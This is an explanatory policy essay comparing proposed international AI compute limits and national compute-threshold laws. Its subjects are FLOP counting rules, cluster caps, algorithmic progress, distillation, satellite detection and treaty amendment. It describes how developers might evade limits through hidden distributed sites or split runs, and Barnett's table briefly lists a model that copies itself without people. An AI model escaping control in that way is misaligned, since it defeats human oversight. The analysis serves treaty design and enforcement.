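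Article IV has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them available to download. A treaty cannot realistically stop people from using those models, but it could prevent large improvements to them, which is the purpose of the lower limit.

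Under the draft's counting rule, developers can't lower their operation count by changing the number format. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a developer does 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, converting them to 16-bit equivalents would presumably halve the total, so the actual count applies. With 32-bit numbers, the conversion would raise the total, so the converted figure applies.

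An earlier draft treaty lacks such a rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this excludes the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that now makes up most training.

The technical body's director can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the director considers safe, and either council member can veto them. An exception can let a run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the monitored range a presumption of approval. The draft does not define medical technology. A large general-purpose model trained partly on medical journals could answer doctors' questions and do many other things, so inspectors would have to examine the training data and the finished model as well as the application form.

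Many specialised tools would never need an exception. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay by Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. That is roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, far below even the monitoring threshold. Exceptions will be harder to decide for large models that have a worthy purpose but abilities well beyond it.

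### The supporting limit on chips

A limit on training is of little use if developers can train in secret, so Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find and move the clusters, and would have to update their registers at least every 90 days.

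The definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips that work together from different places, and machines joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than an ordinary internet connection can carry. Without the part about links, an owner could avoid the definition by putting 16 chips in each of ten neighbouring buildings and running a cable between them.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 so that the two articles would fit together. They assume training with 8-bit numbers at half the chips' top speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. At that speed, each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 16 do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

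- To reach 10²² FLOP, divide 10²² by 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The answer is about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- To reach 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about 730 days or two years.

An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could thus pass the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Few developers would wait that long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic, and in that time the 16 chips would complete a little over a third of the computation. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is much less well protected. The same chips would reach it in about 73 days, so someone could illegally improve a downloaded model without ever owning an illegal cluster.

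Enforcing the limit depends on finding the clusters that are too big. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot data centres equivalent to about 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no unusual external cooling equipment. On the assumptions above, those 100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. To find sites this small, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and the tracking of new chips. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

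### Why the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000

Other proposals would prohibit training runs only above a much higher compute limit. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, come from Koopmanschap and Barten's list.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
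| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | Monitored sites only above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, regulated above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP/s when running a model, regulated above 10¹⁸ |

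Koopmanschap and Barten list the third row's figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so none of these figures marks a known danger level. Scaling laws don't provide the answer because, as MIRI explains, they predict the error in a model's predictions rather than what the model can do in the world, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI describes its own choice as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods available when the treaty begins. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough. A single H100 can perform that much computation in about a day, so if the commenter is right, no compute limit could be enforced.

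Proposals differ in how they deal with this uncertainty. MIRI wants new models to stay below the current frontier as a precaution. It also allows for better training methods in the year or two before a treaty could take effect. One estimate is that these would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about three times as productive each year, and the true rate is probably higher. The draft leaves existing models in use, so the public would give up only better ones, which makes the low limit easier to accept.

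The low limit in Miotti's draft would have been far more disruptive. The draft prohibits possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them, so it would have made GPT-4 illegal in the year of its release.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Aguirre chose because it was more than anyone had used so far. The cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that it would probably not stop systems at about human level that could still do great damage, which licensing and strict legal liability are meant to address. Apart from monitoring medium-sized runs, the MIRI draft has no comparable safeguard for models below its limit, so it relies more on the limit itself.

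Higher limits are easier to enforce. The last column of the next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each limit in nine months, using the same speed assumptions as before.

| Limit | Examples of models above it | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, GLM-5 | About 43 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4, Inflection-2, Gemini Ultra | About 430 |
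| 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok-3, Grok 4 | About 4,300 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None with a public estimate | About 43,000 |

A site with 43,000 chips would be hard to hide from satellites, while one with 43 could be in an office. Raising the limit therefore makes violations easier to find, but it also permits more capable models.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered models that are now fairly ordinary. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ would have covered the first GPT-4 but not models such as Llama-3 70B and Yi Lightning, which Epoch AI places just below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, which gives an idea of how many a ban at that level would prevent. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's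 Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

No known training run has passed 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. But developers often withhold the details needed for an estimate, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would double from Grok 4's total to 10²⁷ in roughly five months. The limit was above every existing model when Aguirre proposed it, but an undisclosed run may already have passed it.

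The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human* applies to running a model, which a training limit does not restrict. About 100,000 H100s can reach that speed at their peak. Aguirre would apply the limit to a whole AI system, including any models and other software that work together. A drafter who adopts it has to say when many copies of a model count as one system. A thousand copies presumably would if they were dividing up a single research project, but not if they were answering unrelated questions. Many real deployments are somewhere in between.

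### What the drafter still has to decide

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters through learning or search, which includes methods other than today's standard one. But Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run separately and have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could improve a model twenty times using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time. The total would be 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, above the post-training limit, but each run would be too small to require reporting.

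The nuclear test treaties solved a similar problem by setting a combined limit for groups of explosions. An AI treaty could count all the training a model has received since a fixed date, whoever carried it out. A clause might prohibit "any training that brings the total computation applied to a model since entry into force above 10²³ FLOP" and apply the higher limit to models trained from scratch. Developers would then have to keep a record of each model's training history and pass it on with the weights.

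Heim and Koessler argue against counting post-training computation towards a limit. Post-training usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as the first large training run, and at most 14 per cent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies also adapt the same model, and each would have to recalculate the total. But they also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Regulators can ignore that gain if they use the limit only to choose which models to test, because they will test the improved model later, but they can't ignore it if the limit is a prohibition with no later test. The figures also date from 2024, before developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason.

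Another difficulty is whether failed runs should count toward the limit. *Keep the Future Human* does not count trial models that developers examine and discard, since nothing from them is in the final model. But developers learn from these trials, and the last run may succeed because of a hundred discarded ones. The MIRI definition includes large searches in which a developer trains many variants to find the best settings, which suggests that the variants' compute is counted together. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the training done before the copy was saved ought to count, because it is part of the model.

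The rules differ most in how they treat data generated by another model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, then spends 10²² FLOP training a small one on its answers. The MIRI definition counts the small model's run as 10²² FLOP, because generating the answers doesn't adjust any parameters. Aguirre would add the large model's training and the compute used to generate the data, so the small model would count as more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's count better reflects where the small model's abilities came from. It also makes his proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP stricter than the same limit in a treaty that counts only the final run.

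The wider count is hard to carry out because AI-written text is all over the internet, and no developer can trace the computation behind every page. Aguirre would stop tracing wherever a person has made a significant change to the material, but inspectors could keep arguing about what counts as significant. A cut-off date that exempted text from before chatbots became common would be easier to apply. Another option is to count only data that the developer generated or bought for training.

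Someone must also have the power to change the limit. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year and lets a future agency adjust the thresholds, or lift the ban if it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation. Any change must come quickly. Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took nearly 20 months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would drop to about a sixth of its original level in that time.

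In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus. If China and the United States disagreed about an emergency reduction, the old, higher limit would return. A drafter more worried about acting too late could instead keep a reduction in force until the council votes to cancel it, and require consensus only for an increase. But governments might be slower to sign a treaty that allowed an official to tighten it without their consent.

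## How a compute limit loses its meaning and how it can be maintained

A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes less restrictive over time because the models that developers can train with that much compute get better every year. Developers can also add capability in ways the limit doesn't count, for instance by training on a stronger model's answers or running a model for longer. And they can do training that should count at sites inspectors don't know about. Whoever maintains the limit needs a way to detect each of these and a rule for how to respond.

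### How fast the required computation falls

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute a capability needs. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take between 3.3 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a year from now.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The study covered only the first large training run, not post-training.

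The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests and picked out each model that had reached a given score with less computation than any before it. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the computation needed for that score fell each year. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

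The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up with a known capability, which includes help from stronger models and gains from post-training. The data are also thin. Many of Scher's trend lines are fitted to fewer than eight models, and one implies that the computation needed falls about 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Ho, gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

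Statistical models avoid such absurd results but depend on their assumptions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated growth by a factor of 6 a year with their main method and 20 with a different way of fitting the same kind of model. Another assumption, made in one of Ho's papers, is that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

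The catch-up rate matters more for a treaty, because the worry is that someone will reach a known danger with a small run. But a ban would also remove some of what drives catch-up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better methods help large runs far more than small ones. They estimate that about a decade of progress cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of the largest recent runs, but perhaps by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If new methods help mainly at larger scales, a cap on the size of runs would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this possibility, but also the possibility that researchers who can't scale up get better at small runs. Treaty drafters can't count on the slowdown, especially since Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only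 up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated beyond that.

Algorithmic progress is visible when a small training run matches an older, larger one. Scher gives the example of two Qwen models from Alibaba. The second appeared about seven and a half months after the first, took roughly a tenth of the computation and scored higher. A treaty body could keep a set of reference models and record, every few months, the smallest run that has matched each one. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained between its monitoring and prohibition thresholds, and these would supply some of the data.

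### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years

If progress multiplies the value of each operation by 3 every year, the value grows 27-fold in three years, or 1,000-fold if the yearly multiple is 10.

| | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Run that would be needed today to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Limit that would hold capability at today's level | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
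| Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower limit | 27 days | 18 hours |
| Time until a run of 10²² FLOP can do what 10²⁴ does today | 4.2 years | 2 years |

In the slower case, a legal run could produce a model of roughly GPT-4's class by today's methods. In the faster case, it could match a run larger than any with a public compute estimate. The last row is more serious for the MIRI draft, which doesn't require developers to report runs below 10²² FLOP. Once they can reach today's banned capability with less computation than that, they can do so without telling anyone.

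Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the cost of that capability would fall to about a sixtieth in three years.

### Capability that the count leaves out

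Distillation lets a small training run benefit from a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training computation. A rule that counts only the final run would leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its model Claude to seven laboratories in China. But these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to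 China's wider AI sector.

Distillation helps a small model approach the stronger model it learns from, but doesn't by itself take it further. If a treaty stopped all larger runs, distilled models could catch up with the best existing model and would then need some other source of improvement. The level they could reach may still be high, because the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, including as teachers. The signs of distillation are a small model that scores far above others trained with the same computation, and a customer who sends a stronger model huge numbers of systematic questions.

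A developer can also get more from a permitted model by using more computation for inference, when the model produces answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the training thresholds now in law or policy imposes any duties related to inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more computation in training can cut the computation needed for inference about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of training might match a model trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP by using about ten times as much computation for each answer.

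The trade has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to use most of it. But it also includes results in which performance kept improving as computation grew 10,000-fold. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference require a large cluster, inspectors may already be watching that cluster. This is less reassuring for harms that need little computation, and Scher cites a study in which each successful software exploit cost about $24 in inference.

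Testers can run each model at several inference budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, its training compute understates what it can do. Drafters could then add a second, lower training threshold for systems that use unusually large amounts of inference compute, though inspectors would have to measure inference compute as well.

Post-training has weakened the link between computation and capability even among the largest models. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training computation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so the decrease may be temporary. A series of large gains between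 versions of the same base model would suggest that the link is still weakening. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss gains from post-training because companies publish little about how much computation it takes, so the true rate of progress could be higher.

### When inspectors can no longer find the chips

A developer who can't hide one large site could use several small ones. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites exchange and combine their changes. This takes much less bandwidth than exchanging data at every step. At the speed MIRI assumes, 43 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months, so three sites of 16 chips would be enough if communication between them caused no delay. Under the MIRI draft, the three sites would count as one undeclared cluster, but inspectors would still have to find them.

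Barnett suggests several responses. A treaty could cap the memory of undeclared clusters, which would limit the size of the models they can train, or allow them fewer chips. Internet providers could look for the data transfers that such training produces, although a skilled developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the operators directly. Meanwhile, large AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

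Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a control stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, finding hidden chips stops working, but the other two remain fairly effective because inspectors can cut the power to a known building and only a few factories make advanced chips.

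This is mostly because of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically has an array of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The figure comes from a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

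Those results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip records give only a loose upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, public research has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

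A site of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and 2.3 × 10²⁶ in nine months. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit of a few times 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress widens this gap by reducing the number of chips a capability needs. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years, or 10 if efficiency grows tenfold every year. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the breaking point is based on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

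### Hooker's critique two years on

The researcher Sara Hooker made several of these objections in 2024, when governments had begun to write compute thresholds into their rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's critique already covered inference, which current thresholds ignore. Defenders such as Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold only has to pick out models for closer examination, and that regulators can update it.

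Later work supports Hooker's description of the relationship. Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ by more than a factor of ten, and GPT-5 showed that a company can improve its best model while using less training computation. Hooker's prediction that thresholds would fail has held up less well for rules that use them as a filter. *Beyond Training* examines the same loopholes but still finds training thresholds useful for a first selection, though not for governing a model after training. Large models also still need large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training computation for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. *Beyond Training* also describes a detailed proposal for updating the EU's threshold, but how to enforce any inference rule remains an open problem.

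The defenders' reply is much weaker for a ban, because no later test would correct a mistake. Under the MIRI draft, a dangerous model trained with less than 10²² FLOP would be legal, so Hooker's objection applies in full unless someone keeps updating the limit.

### Which losses governments could reverse

Lowering a compute limit is easier than undoing the developments that made it too high. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each would be.

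| Barnett's rating | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
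| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress continues; new methods or inference scaling make training limits obsolete; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases a model that can run and copy itself without people |

Most of the reversible losses are political. For example, a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. Nobody can make researchers forget a published method, and trained models are similar because people can copy them. Barnett's rating for chips is less clear-cut. Determined governments could regain control of chips in a few hidden sites, but chips spread around the world might be beyond recovery.

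These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and the paper does not measure the point at which any of the losses becomes final. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may recognise such a point only after passing it. A reader who thinks the danger is remote could accept every rating in the table and still prefer to wait, because early controls have drawbacks too.

### Changing the limit

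A treaty could lower the limit automatically on a fixed schedule. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would go from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³, then 1.1 × 10²³ and then 3.7 × 10²². Developers would know the figures in advance, and no government could block a reduction. But the schedule has to assume a rate of progress. If methods actually improved tenfold a year, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If the schedule assumed tenfold progress and methods improved only threefold, the limit would be 37 times too low and would stop work that the treaty meant to allow. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years of progress at the usual rate.

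The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall as well. An allowance of 16 H100s, divided by three each year, comes to less than one chip after three years. Inspectors would then have to watch individual machines and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. The falling training limit would also block useful small models. It would reach 10²⁰ FLOP, about what AlphaFold took to train, in a little over eight years if divided by three each year, or in four years if divided by ten. A schedule of falling limits might sustain a short pause, but hardly one lasting the decades that MIRI has in mind, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into better methods.

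Emergency powers suit a sudden discovery better. The MIRI draft gives the head of its technical body a 30-day power to change the FLOP limits, the size of undeclared clusters and the boundary of restricted research together. Thirty days is short, though, when researchers need months of new models to estimate a trend. Drafters could agree beforehand on the evidence needed to use the power, so that governments don't argue about it during an emergency. For example, the power could apply whenever someone matches a reference model with a tenth of its original computation.

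A treaty also needs rules for raising the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty could end. Finke grades possible conditions by how well they reflect the actual risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. An expiry date is easy to verify but is no evidence of safety. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness reflects the risk best, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough. An absence of AI accidents is easier to check, but someone could stage accidents to keep the limit low, and a period without accidents under the limit would not show that larger models were safe.

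Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension would need their consent, so a state that wanted to end the limit might withhold its consent and let the agreement lapse. Drafters could guard against this by making continuation the default. States could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

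If a compute limit stayed unchanged for five years, better methods would multiply what a permitted run can achieve by about 240 if they improved threefold each year, and by 100,000 if they improved tenfold. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development.

The growth of chip stocks during a pause separately limits how long the pause can last, because a state that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries whose computing power doubles every six months, with one country six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, each country needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example,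 after 18.9 months the cost of monitoring exceeds what either country gains from cooperating. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

Gan's dates are based on a scenario rather than measurements, so they deserve little weight. The mechanism is still a reason to limit the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, cap chip production.

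## How national laws have defined the models they cover

Since 2023, legislators have written compute thresholds into law, almost always to decide which companies must report and take precautions and hardly ever to forbid anything. These laws are still useful to someone drafting a ban, because lawyers have had to settle questions that the MIRI draft leaves open, such as who is responsible for a model that two companies trained in turn. Some of the laws also use a developer's finances, alongside its compute, to determine whether they apply.

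### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, but its rules on general-purpose models only impose duties. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that provide one must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

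Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law treats training computation as evidence of these capabilities and presumes that a model has them once its cumulative total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model reaches this threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

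The Commission can also place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and an annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. The Commission has to justify including a model below the threshold, whereas the provider of a model above it has to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the category.

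A treaty could copy the rebuttable presumption fairly easily, since rebutting it would work much like applying for an exemption. The use of test results and user numbers to cover more models is harder to copy. Those figures exist only for finished models, so an inspector who used them to extend a ban would be outlawing models that their developers had built legally.

The EU count is broader than MIRI's, which leaves out the generation of synthetic data. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU counts all computation meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as the first training run, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Unlike Aguirre's count, the EU list does not mention the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

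The Act's basic definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission added one in guidelines published in July 2025. As SAIG summarises them, a model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. This criterion is only indicative. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, does not qualify because its only task, transcribing speech, is too narrow.

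The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the cutoff would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for any other.

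Judging by Heim and Koessler's figures, very little fine-tuning uses close to a third of the original model's training compute, so the Commission's one-third threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties that the original provider already has. MIRI's post-training limit, which is not meant to assign such duties, is far stricter, at about 3 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

The European Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. By 2025, about 30 models were above the threshold, so it no longer captured only models at that level. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original number.

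### The line at 10²⁶

American drafters mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more computation than that. The order also set thresholds of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, and 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

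The order's separate limit for biological data was useful to anyone worried about pathogens, but no later law described here has one. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the order's biological limit and a hundredth of its general one. The biological limit covered only models trained on "primarily" biological sequence data, so a developer could have escaped it by mixing in enough ordinary text that biological sequences made up less than half of the data. The resulting model might have been just as capable in biology.

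California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics pointed out that the threshold would eventually cover ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so the sponsors also required that the computation had cost at least $100 million. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations produced a new covered model, while fine-tuning it with less produced only a "derivative" of the old one.

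A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It defines a frontier model as one designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. SB 53 replaces SB 1047's cost condition with a test of the developer's size, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* gives as revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Developers above that figure have extra duties, mainly to publish a safety framework and follow it.

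The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a $100 million cost condition like SB 1047's, and it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Few legal texts address distillation. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

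South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree. The decree put the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies the duties only to systems that also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has the most detailed definitions so far. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, has also taken in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI in that time. For a "very large" one, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a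 commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier.

The spending test fills a gap in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. That draft relied on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without being subject to its requirements. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

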